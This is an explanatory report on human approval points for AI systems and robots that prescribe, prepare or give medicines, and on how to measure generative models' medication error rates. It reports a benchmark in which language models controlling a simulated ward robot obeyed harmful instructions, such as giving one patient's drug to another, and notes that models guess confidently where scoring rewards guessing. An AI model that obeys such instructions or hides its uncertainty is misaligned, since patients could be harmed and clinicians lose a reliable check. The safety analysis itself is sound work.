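# Human approval requirements for AI systems that prescribe, prepare or give medicines

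## How a dose reaches a patient, and where AI and robots take part

Medication use is the process that turns a decision to treat into a drug inside a patient's body. In a hospital it has six steps: a prescriber orders the medicine, a pharmacist verifies the order, staff prepare the dose, a person or a machine carries it to the ward, a nurse gives it, and staff monitor its effects. Machines have helped at most of these steps for decades. Generative AI models, such as large language models, are a newer addition, and they compose their output instead of choosing from a fixed list. From a patient's notes, such a model might write "vancomycin 1 g every 12 hours", but it could write "10 g" just as fluently. Under a human approval requirement, the order remains a proposal until an authorised person accepts, changes or rejects it. The step at which the system stops and waits for that decision is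 called an approval point.

### One dose, six steps

For example, a doctor treating a bloodstream infection might enter an order in the electronic record for 1 g of vancomycin, an antibiotic, to be given into a vein every 12 hours. Before signing, the doctor should check the patient's allergies, weight and kidney function, since the kidneys clear the drug. A licensed person does the prescribing, except in pilots such as Utah's, in which AI issues some prescriptions.

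A pharmacist then checks the order against the patient's record, looking for a dose too high for weak kidneys, an interaction with another drug, or an allergy that the doctor missed. Hospitals vary in how strictly they require this check, and some release certain orders without it. In Turkey, 69.2% of the hospitals in *Adoption rates of electronic health records in Turkish Hospitals* reported an electronically documented second check by pharmacists before the drug left for the ward. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital pharmacies* reports that 73.4% of US hospitals use autoverification, in which software releases orders that meet preset rules without a pharmacist looking at them first. The figure comes from a survey of 324 pharmacy directors, probably the 2023 edition that Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) published as *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings*.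 It counts hospitals, not orders, and a hospital may autoverify only a few low-risk items.

The next step is preparation. Vancomycin for infusion usually starts as a powder, which someone must dissolve, measure and inject into an infusion bag without letting bacteria in. In the same American survey, 2.9% of hospitals used a robot for this job, and about a third used no technology at all for sterile preparation. One robot, I.V. Station, handles every stage from dissolving to final dilution. Teng, Ding and See (2022) report in *Use of Robots in Critical Care* that its doses in a neonatal unit came within 5% of the target. It saved time on large batches but was slower on small ones. Breakdowns wasted some medicine, and the machine stood idle for 9.5 days in a year.

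A newer machine at a Beijing hospital has three arms, one each for the bag, the vial and the syringe. A pharmacist fills its drawers, logs each item's name and quantity, and taps the screen when a prescription arrives, according to Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Robots automate behind-the-scenes pharmacy work, ease pharmacists' burden*. Before the robot can handle a new medicine, staff must enter its container, dosage, compatibility and handling method. This workflow is largely deterministic, meaning that people write its rules in advance, so designers can specify and test the response to every recognised input.

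Tablets and ready-made doses often come from automated dispensing cabinets, which Zaidan, Rustom and colleagues (2016), in *Nurses' perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets*, describe as computer-controlled systems that store, dispense and track drugs on the ward. In 86.1% of American hospitals, most regular doses reach the nurse this way. *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice* explains why cabinets were introduced. Pharmacies used to fill a bin of doses for each patient, but orders changed during the day and the bins lagged behind. Robots that filled the bins saved labour but did not remove this lag. A cabinet normally opens for a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. It also has an emergency override, which inadequately trained staff can misuse, according to *Conceptual Framework of the Impact of Health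 Technology on Healthcare System*.

Some hospitals also run a robot in the central pharmacy, and the amount of human handling varies a lot. Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, describes a robot that picks, packages and sorts the day's doses from barcodes and record data with no human intervention. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* examines a robot in Kobe, Japan, that only moves the right storage bin within reach. A pharmacist or an assistant then picks out the packs, and a camera or a scale confirms the quantity.

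A porter, a technician or a cart may deliver the dose. The best-known cart is TUG, which drives itself through hospital corridors. In the intensive care study that Teng and colleagues reviewed, pharmacy staff loaded it and entered the stops, and nurses unloaded it. The hospital did not use the cart for controlled drugs or "stat" doses, which patients need at once. The average time between the pharmacy receiving an order and dispatching it fell from 73.9 to 52 minutes. However, nurses took over the sorting and storing that technicians used to do. *ORB* (2025) notes that TUG cannot handle objects dexterously, so it could hardly do this work.

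At the bedside, the nurse checks the "five rights": right patient, right drug, right dose, right route and right time. The first three are meant to catch a bag that is labeled for another patient, holds a different antibiotic, or contains a dose that the doctor has since lowered. Route matters because vancomycin taken by mouth mostly stays in the gut and would do little for an infection in the blood. Time matters because a dose given hours early adds to what remains of the last one. Many nurses now scan the patient's wristband and the package, a check that *Digital Health Revolution in Saudi Arabia* links to the five rights.

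When nurses check the five rights, they compare the medicine they are about to give with the order. This is a poor test of whether the order is right. If a model writes a dose that is wrong for the patient and nobody catches it before it reaches the nurse, the scan will match and the nurse will give the dose. Bedside approval therefore cannot replace a pharmacist's review, at least not without giving the nurse the pharmacist's information and time.

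Once the bag is hung, an infusion pump controls the flow. The nurse programs the rate, and a "smart" pump alerts staff if the rate goes outside preset limits (Pepito, Acaso and colleagues, 2025, *Opportunities, Challenges, and Future Directions for the Integration of Automation*). From the start of the infusion, the nurse watches for flushing or a rash. The laboratory measures the drug in the blood, and a doctor or pharmacist may adjust the next dose, which starts the process again with a new order.

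### Carrying a medicine and giving it

Headlines about "medication robots" often conflate four jobs: carrying a medicine, preparing it, dispensing it (releasing the right item for a particular patient) and administering it (getting it into the body). If a mistake happens in any of the first three, someone later in the process might still notice it before the patient receives the medicine. After administration, staff can only monitor the patient and give an antidote if one exists.

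Machines such as pumps already administer drugs, and a few devices do more. McSleepy, an experimental system for surgery, adjusts anaesthetic drugs by itself using measurements of pain, muscle movement and depth of consciousness. Home dispensers only release tablets at set times, and the patient still has to swallow them. Home robots do even less. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* (Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues, 2023) lists several that remind people to take their medicine, one that alerts relatives if they haven't, and one in laboratory tests that can fetch the medicine.

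Among the hospital robots that the same review classes as medication-delivery systems, only TUG was in routine use. *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a broader review, covered 199 reports on ward robots, nearly half of them Chinese patents. It also found that most of the robots were not yet in use, with 71.9% in design, 12.6% in testing and 15.6% in use. Forty-five reports were about delivering medicines and other items, twelve were about preparing intravenous drugs, and only seven were about giving infusions. The search ended in June 2023, so it misses newer robots.

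The same researchers timed nurses' work with 7,073 patients in six Chinese hospitals. Delivering medicines and other items took 1.9 minutes per patient per day, while giving infusions took 4.9 minutes and changing infusion containers another 5.4. If those timings are roughly typical, most of the labour to save is in giving medicines at the bedside, the step where robots are scarcest and mistakes are hardest to undo. Hospitals and manufacturers will therefore have a reason to keep trying to automate it.

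Software is also removing steps between the prescription and the patient. In 2026 a hospital trust in Coventry and Warwickshire became the first in England to connect its dispensing cabinets and robotics directly to the patient record, according to Yesil (2026) in *NHS Integrates Drug Robotics into Patient Records*. This helps nurses, who no longer have to switch between separate programs. But if a hospital ever lets a model write into the record, fewer people will handle the model's order before the drug is released.

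### Robots that run on generative models

As of December 2026, no hospital appears to let a robot driven by a generative model give medicines to patients in routine care. So far there are trials, product announcements and simulations.

The robots that do meet patients mostly talk to them or fetch things. Tauro and Caiani tested one that explains diseases and treatments (*A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication*, 2026). Alter-Ego, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall, has been on trial since April 2026 in a Milan ward for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. It brings water, guides patients to treatment and passes their pain scores to the nurses (The Star, *'Alter-Ego'*, 2026). It does not give out pills, and the neurologist Rachele Piras said in eNCA's *Meet Alter-Ego* that "no-one has considered directly delegating the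 administration of pills" to it. The same report mentions as a reason that nurses pick up signs of a patient's physical and mental state while they hand out medicine. The ward could lose those observations even if a robot delivered every pill correctly.

Pharmacies are further along in using robots and AI behind the counter. In Shanghai, a humanoid robot finds medicine boxes and restocks a hospital's dispensing machine, according to 韩海峰 (Han Haifeng, 2026) in *机器人进药房、大模型进系统！*, which draws on the manufacturer's account. The robot is still being trained to fill prescriptions and hand out medicines at the window. The manufacturer has also added DeepSeek-R1, a generative language model, to its dispensing software, where it can help identify and match drugs. In Beijing, the founder of the company behind the three-armed machine wants to give it a "brain" by the end of 2026, and told Wang and Zhang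 that a pharmacist would still have to approve any handling plan before the robot starts mixing. Aigazine presents EASO, a humanoid robot, as covering everything from storage to the bedside, but it has only been announced, and there is no evidence yet of routine use.

In research prototypes, a language model usually runs on top of ordinary robot software and turns a plain-language request into a sequence of ready-made skills. *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025) gives the example of a request to take surgical tools to an operating room, which becomes grabbing the kit, going to the room and handing it over. Each skill may be thoroughly tested, but the model chooses and orders the skills anew for each request.

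*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested that layer by putting 72 language models in control of a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. Each model received 270 harmful instructions. One was to give patient A the medicine labelled for patient B, which breaches the first of the five rights. The models' responses violated medical ethics 54.4% of the time, averaged over all nine kinds of harm. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. Extra training on medical text did not significantly improve safety overall. The test measured how often models followed harmful instructions, not how often they made mistakes in carrying out proper ones, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could. Models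 released since April 2026 may do better. But a ward robot will sometimes receive a mistaken instruction from a tired human, and on these results the model is a weak safeguard against it.

Generative models can control a robot's movements precisely. In *MedVLA*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a model that interprets images and text to direct a robot implanting flexible electrodes. It succeeded in 95 of 100 trials, compared with 8% and 15% for two general-purpose robot models. They achieved this partly by restricting the model to a set of permitted functions. The trials involved no medicines, and a 5% failure rate would be very poor for a drug round.

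Precise movement also does not reduce hallucination, which is model output that is false or unsupported by its sources but presented as fact. A model running a drug round might generate a report that it scanned patient A's wristband when the log has no record of a scan, or that the patient's kidneys are healthy when nobody has tested them.

### In, on and out of the loop

How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. A mission-critical system is one whose failure defeats its purpose, which here means one whose failure can injure a patient. The pump running vancomycin is mission-critical. A robot that brings water can also be, because many people with ALS have trouble swallowing and can choke on a drink. The assessment should therefore cover the patient as well as the device.

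A human can be in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop of such a system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. For example, WDBOT, a delivery robot that Ohneberg and colleagues list as under field test, goes round the patients with a nurse, who checks the medicine and confirms on a tablet that it may be dispensed. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as an anaesthetist does with McSleepy. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or watches the action as it happens, as with an autoverified order. A pharmacist may read the list of autoverified orders the next morning, but this retrospective review can only correct the next dose, not one already given.

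These labels apply to individual actions, and one machine can perform actions with different labels. TUG navigates without anyone's permission but carries only what pharmacy staff have loaded. If a whole product is labelled "human in the loop", a hospital can't tell which of the product's actions need a person's approval.

Anyone who designs or evaluates such a system must decide which actions need approval, who can give it, and how much review is enough. Moving a locked drawer down a corridor probably doesn't need approval and raising an infusion rate probably does, but many actions are less clear. The nurse at the bedside can confirm the patient and the time, but may have neither the authority nor the laboratory results to judge the dose. Even a one-minute review of each prescription would take one pharmacist more than eight hours a day at the Kobe hospital, whose pharmacy handles about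 500 daily.

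## Measuring how often generative models get medication tasks wrong

How much of that review is worth doing depends on how often the model is wrong and how badly. Published error rates for generative models on clinical tasks range from under 1% to over 60%. The studies tested different models on different tasks and counted different things, so a hospital that relies on a single figure will probably mislead itself.

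### Why models hallucinate

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train it on a large body of text, typically to predict each next word. This favours probable text, and an order for 10 g of vancomycin can be nearly as probable as one for 1 g because they differ by only one character.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every document in it were correct. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is to sort a half-and-half mix of statements into valid and false ones. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the sorting goes badly, the model must be giving many false statements as much probability as true ones, so it will sometimes write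 false ones too. In symbols:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their real share of the training text. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Ordinary pretraining also keeps δ small, which leaves the sorting error as the main term.

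A model can't reliably sort true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern and the training text hardly mentions them. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts appearing exactly once in the training text sets a rough lower limit on the model's error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. Drug doses are less arbitrary than birthdays, because body weight and related drugs offer clues. But the usual adult dose of paracetamol appears in a great many documents, while the dose of a rarely used antibiotic for a premature baby with failing kidneys might appear in one or none. The model can still produce a plausible-looking dose for that baby.

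In the second stage, developers train the model further to be useful and accurate, which removes many errors. Models still guess because of how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". If a model has a 40% chance of being right about a dose, a guess scores 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model tuned for these tests will guess. The researchers propose stating a confidence target, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The same guess then scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 points on average, so "I don't know" becomes the better answer.

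Kalai and colleagues dispute the view of some researchers that hallucination is unavoidable in language models. They point out that a system could avoid it by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else, although such a system would be much less useful.

### Mistakes about the patient

A model can give the correct textbook dose and still propose it for someone who shouldn't have it. The best evidence of this on real patients comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave patients' coded records from Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, to gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They asked it to identify medication safety problems and propose what to do about them. The model had no drug reference to consult,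 and the records contained no free-text notes. An experienced clinician graded its output for 277 patients. The researchers deliberately included many complicated patients, so the results are not rates for the general population.

The system did well at detecting whether a patient had a problem. It flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found one, and it cleared 59 of the 71 who had none. But its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), meaning that it either identified every problem and the right remedy or correctly reported no problems.

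The researchers identified 178 failures, of which only 25 (14%) were factual errors. For example, the system described Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, as containing clopidogrel in one case, as a calcium channel blocker in another and as an opioid in a third. The other 153 failures came from mishandling the patient's situation. One woman was taking 3.75 mg of ramipril as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet provides that dose. The system called this a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Another patient, a frail 80-year-old, had come off four kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier, and the system recommended restarting all four.

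A clinician judged that, if staff had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of these failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm because the system advised stopping verapamil at once without recognising that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate. Normand and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from these results, since reviews of long-term medicines may offer fewer chances for serious harm than emergency prescribing. Staff also have far less time to notice a wrong infusion rate on a ward than a mistake in a long-term prescription.

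Two weaknesses in the study's design are that it relied on one clinician's verdicts and that the clinician saw the system's answer before judging each patient. To estimate the effect of seeing the answer, the researchers ran the system ten times on each patient. They calculated that a fresh run would match the clinician's verdict on whether there was a problem in 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician had seen. The difference suggests that seeing the answer swayed the clinician, so the true performance is probably somewhat worse than the headline figures.

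Models can also make mistakes because they lack local knowledge. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a tool that advised clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of its 1,469 responses (3.4%). The tool once interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

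Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that drafts from six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, frequently omitted follow-up questions and used irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In a prescribing system, failing to ask for missing information is as much a problem of software design as of the model. If the software requires a dose but provides no way to request a missing kidney test, the model will have to give a dose without the result.

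### Exams, and a comparison with pharmacists

Models look much better on exams. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models released between November 2024 and May 2025 on reviewing prescriptions for errors. They also gave 27 hospital pharmacists a 100-question version of the test. On the 51 questions with one correct option, Grok-4 scored 94.1%, the most senior pharmacists 90.2% and the most junior 83.3%. On ten questions with several correct options, the best model got 80% entirely right, while no group of pharmacists got more than 23.3%.

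The remaining 39 questions were closer to real work. Each described a patient and a prescription, and the test-taker had to find the problem and suggest a remedy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.431 out of 1, compared with 0.322 for the senior group of pharmacists and 0.245 for the junior group. Any answer that mislabelled the type of error scored zero, which lowered the scores of both humans and models.

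These results are good evidence that leading models have a broad knowledge of pharmacology, but weaker evidence that a model would catch more errors than a pharmacist on a ward. The pharmacists sat the exam without the reference books they would normally use. All the questions came from training textbooks, which supply the relevant facts and leave out irrelevant ones. Some of those textbooks may also have been in the models' training data.

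Models did much worse on a harder exam, *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 2,443 simulated consultations. Each was followed by a choice of three drugs: one unrelated to the complaint, one that treated it but was unsafe for the patient, and one that treated it safely. The best of eight models, DeepSeek-R1, chose the safe drug in 59.3% of the cases involving a contraindication (a condition that rules a drug out) and in 38.1% of those involving a drug interaction. On interactions, the other seven models scored below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing. They must have chosen one of the wrong drugs more often than guessing would, presumably the unsafe one that treated the complaint.

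I would not read the figure of 38.1% as a forecast for a hospital, though.

The answer key came from a drug database, and GPT-4 rather than a clinician screened the cases. A drug counted as safe if it lacked the risk written into the conversation, even if a doctor might have had other reasons to avoid it. All eight models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Giving the model drug information prevents some of these errors. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model without this information hallucinated on 42 of 213 prescriptions (19.7%). Nineteen of the errors were wrong dosing advice, sixteen were interactions that the package inserts did not list, and seven were false indications. When the researchers supplied drug information, the model hallucinated on 10 prescriptions (4.7%). Eight of the ten errors concerned interactions, mostly in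 prescriptions that combined more than two drugs. A reference text would have corrected the Monomil XL errors in the NHS study, but it would not have shown that the frail 80-year-old's treatment goals had changed.

No medication-error figures appear to have been published yet for models released in late 2026. Newer models will probably make fewer factual mistakes. It is harder to predict how much they will improve on contextual mistakes, which arise partly because the model never receives some of the relevant information.

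### Notes and summaries

A model can cause a medication error without prescribing anything. If it omits a penicillin allergy from a summary, the doctor who relies on that summary may order penicillin.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports on 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts.

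The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this standard, 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more dangerous, which is true of individual errors, but there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, so a test that ignores omissions would miss most of the major errors. Notes written by humans have omissions too, averaging one error and four omissions each in earlier work that the researchers cite.

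Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, compared five models on 20 published case reports, using seven medically trained annotators. When putting events in order, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6%, and o1, which reasons at length before answering, had a rate of 0.25%. For interpreting laboratory results, the rates were 18.7% and 0.25%. The gap between the models is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers flag a possible discrepancy in the data for one Gemini model, and the annotators' agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the same GPT-4o timeline, one annotator objected to a missing gastric bypass, another to the timing of two doctor's visits, and a third to findings placed at the wrong point.

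The largest recent figure comes from Epic's IP Insights, a tool already built into hospital record systems that summarises patients' records. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated it across seven hospitals in a preprint of August 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual statements, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% as hallucinated. The detector had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of statements in a validation set of only five summaries. A 3% error rate could shift the result by up to about three percentage points in either direction, and five summaries are too few to be sure that the detector's error rate is that low.

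The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so this does not mean that 94% of the information was missing. But even a perfect model would omit an allergy that was mentioned only in a note the tool did not use.

Experience at Stanford has been more reassuring. Doctors there received a daily AI-written summary that they could edit or ignore. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations. The published safety outcomes are the ones that physicians reported (epocrates, 2026), so they can't include errors that no physician noticed.

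### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained a hallucination. This can't be compared directly with the 1.47% from the consultation notes, because it is a share of whole summaries and the 1.47% is a share of sentences.

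To convert a per-sentence rate into a per-note rate, we can assume that each sentence independently has the same chance p of containing a hallucination. The chance of at least one hallucination in a note of n sentences is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 20-sentence note with p at 1.47%, this is 1 − 0.9853^20, or about 26%. The notes in that study averaged 29 sentences, which raises the figure to 35%. Converting to the same unit removes most of the apparent difference between the two studies.

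The sentences are not independent, however. A model that gets a drug's name wrong in the history is likely to repeat the error in the plan, and some cases and prompts are much harder than others. One of the 18 set-ups that Asgari and colleagues tried produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer notes. If the hallucinations were grouped three to a note, for instance, all 191 would fit into 64 of the 450 notes, or 14%.

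The summaries behind the Epic figure averaged about 60 statements, so 11.79% means roughly seven flagged statements per summary. If these were spread evenly, nearly every summary would contain at least one.

Error rates per answer depend on how long the answers are and what people ask. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, hallucinations appeared in 40 of 432 answers about heart failure, and the rates for individual chatbots ranged from 5.6% to 14.8%. The NHS study scored each patient as a whole, so for someone on fifteen medicines, a single wrong detail was enough to make the whole result count as wrong.

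Definitions vary as well. Kim and colleagues counted the missing gastric bypass as a hallucination, but Asgari and colleagues would have called it an omission. The theoretical framework that *Innovation (2026)* builds on counts a true statement as a hallucination if it is absent from the source texts. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* does not combine the rates in its 21 sources because of differences like these. Hospitals should be just as reluctant to average them.

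### Testing a system before use

A hospital therefore has to measure its own system's error rate on its own patients before anyone relies on it. The following procedure draws on what went right and wrong in the studies.

1. Choose the unit and the pass mark first. For a prescribing system the natural unit is the single proposal, such as one order for a drug. Staff should write down what counts as an error and what result would stop the project before they see any output.

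2. Use real local cases. One random sample should show the everyday error rate. A second sample should concentrate on difficult patients, such as children, people with weak kidneys, people on many medicines, and anyone receiving a high-alert medicine like insulin or heparin, which is especially likely to cause serious harm when given wrongly. The two results should stay separate. In the NHS study, average scores fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. Both samples need patients who require no change, or the test will not reveal false alarms.

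3. Test the whole system, including its connection to the patient record. A tidy extract prepared by hand would hide the kind of gap found in the Epic tool. Testers can check for it by choosing patients whose allergy appears only in an old note.

4. Have two clinicians decide what they would do before they see the model's answer, and let a third settle disagreements. This avoids the anchoring that Normand and colleagues detected.

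5. Count omissions. Reviewers who only check each statement in the output against the record will find hallucinations, but they also need to go through the record and ask what the output should have included.

6. Grade every error by the harm it would do if staff carried out the proposal unchecked. The World Health Organization's categories (none, mild, moderate, severe and death) are good enough for this. Ten clumsy but harmless suggestions should not outweigh one tenfold overdose of heparin.

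7. Run each case about ten times. In the NHS study, patients whom the system had first cleared stayed clear in only 62.9% of later runs. If a model gives a dangerous dose for a certain patient one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. Ten runs would reveal it about 65% of the time.

8. Plant some false information, such as a drug that doesn't exist. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes chatbots that confidently elaborated on invented medical details, and Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) puts the rate at up to 83% without safeguards. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced it significantly, so testers should use the exact prompt that the hospital will use.

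9. Include enough cases. If a test of n independent cases finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean cases are therefore compatible with a serious error in 1% of orders, which would mean five a day at the Kobe pharmacy with its 500 prescriptions. To bring the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. Repeated runs on one patient don't count as extra cases, because they share that patient's difficulties.

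10. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the data feed. Asgari and colleagues tried having GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing each note, which sounds like an improvement. Compared with an earlier prompt, hallucinations rose from 9 to 54 and major omissions from 24 to 47.

Test results may justify using a model for one task but not for a related one. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that a model tested for nurses' handover notes in Taiwanese hospitals sometimes generated an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers judged that better prompts and compulsory review by nurses did not reduce the risk enough, so they had the software display the measured vital signs directly and kept the model for summarising examination reports.

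## Deciding whether a model may act without a person's approval

A system that passes all of these tests will still propose a wrong dose now and then. The hospital must decide whether to let it carry out its proposals or to have a person approve each one first. The argument for approval has four premises:

1. A wrong dose can do irreversible harm within minutes.
2. Nobody can predict from the input which of a generative model's outputs will be wrong.
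3. Automatic checks miss some of the wrong outputs.
4. A competent person catches a useful share of the ones that remain.

If all four premises are true of an action, letting the model act without a person's approval will expose some patients to harm that approval would have prevented. However, the premises hold much better for some medicines and reviewers than for others.

### Testing the premises

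The case for requiring a person's approval in advance is strongest for fast-acting drugs, because some wrong doses do irreversible harm within minutes. A concentrated potassium solution, injected quickly, can stop the heart. Most medication errors are much less dangerous. *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden of medication error* (Elliott, Camacho and Faria, 2020) estimates that 72.1% could do minor harm at most, 25.8% moderate harm and 2.0% severe harm. Even fatal errors can be slow. Many of the deaths in the paper's data came from bleeding in the stomach or gut caused by warfarin, aspirin or similar painkillers, which usually takes days or weeks to develop. A pharmacist who reviewed such a prescription the next morning could still prevent the harm.

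The danger of an error also depends on the step at which it occurs. Among hospital prescribing errors, 7.3% could cause severe harm, compared with 0.3% of errors in giving the medicine. The 0.3% figure comes from a study of older psychiatric patients, who probably receive few intravenous drugs, so it is likely to be too low for intensive care.

Staff can partly predict a model's errors. They know in advance that a patient on fifteen medicines is a riskier case than a patient on four, but they lack a reliable way to tell which of two similar orders is wrong, and the model may not be much help. According to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, AI is much worse at expressing uncertainty or identifying when it needs help than it is at medical exams. If a model could reliably flag its own mistakes, the hospital could use escalation, sending only the flagged cases to a person.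 The argument for approval therefore requires only that the flags miss some dangerous errors, not that errors are impossible to predict.

Automatic checks can remove many errors. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models calculators built for clinical calculations. Wrong answers fell from 64% to 4.8% for GPT models and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA models. But a calculator given last year's body weight can produce the wrong dose even if its arithmetic is correct. Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, point out that an order can follow the guidelines and still duplicate another medicine, come at the wrong time or be impossible to give. Software can detect the duplicate only if the record lists the other medicine.

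The premise about competent reviewers is the most doubtful of the four. As Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues note, "human in the loop" can describe anything from a quick click to an independent assessment by someone with the authority to reject the proposal. A reviewer may also have reasons to agree with the machine. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the result could lead to needless treatment, but overriding it means extra paperwork and, if the tool is right, legal liability for the delay. The share of errors that reviewers catch varies so much that a hospital has to measure the rate for its own reviewers before relying on them.

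### What nurses can check, and what they would allow

A nurse at the bedside can check things that the record does not contain. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held seven online focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals to discuss five scenarios, including one in which an AI gave persuasive but misleading advice. One nurse said that the numbers on a monitor may be wrong, so they would check them and reassess the patient before acting on advice based on them. A pharmacist who sees the same faulty number in the record will probably agree with the model's advice, which is a good reason to involve someone at the bedside.

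The nurses were especially wary of robots giving medicines. One thought that robots should not do this for now, but might be allowed to under a nurse's supervision if the technology improves. Another would not trust AI with children because the smallest mistake could be fatal. The nurses welcomed help with dose calculations, paperwork and transport as long as they stayed in control. One wanted the robot to ask first so that the nurse could answer "Do it" or "Do not do it", which is what an approval point provides. Their caution was partly about responsibility. One said that if nurses follow AI advice without questioning it and the patient comes to harm, the nurses are at fault because they cannot blame the AI.

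*Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (Tan, Chan and Taye, 2026) reports similar views from 16 ward nurses in Singapore. The nurses wanted to be able to override a robot that malfunctions, and one said that staff would still need to check it for the patient's safety. Another wondered whether a robot would help or create extra work. An approval requirement could easily create extra work if nobody sets aside time for checking.

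Most of these nurses had hardly used the machines they were judging. In Istanbul, 35 of the 38 had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care. Some of the nurses in Singapore also worried that robots would take over their role. Their views are useful evidence about what a nurse can verify and what staff would accept, but not about whether a supervised robot makes fewer mistakes than an unsupervised one.

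### People make medication errors too

One objection to requiring a person's approval is that the people who would give it also make many mistakes. Elliott and colleagues estimated that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year, of which about 66 million (28%) could do moderate or severe harm. The total covers every step from prescribing to monitoring, so it includes errors that someone caught before the patient took the medicine. Prescribers made errors in 4.2% of items in primary care and 9.0% in hospitals, and hospital staff made errors in 18.6% of the doses they gave.

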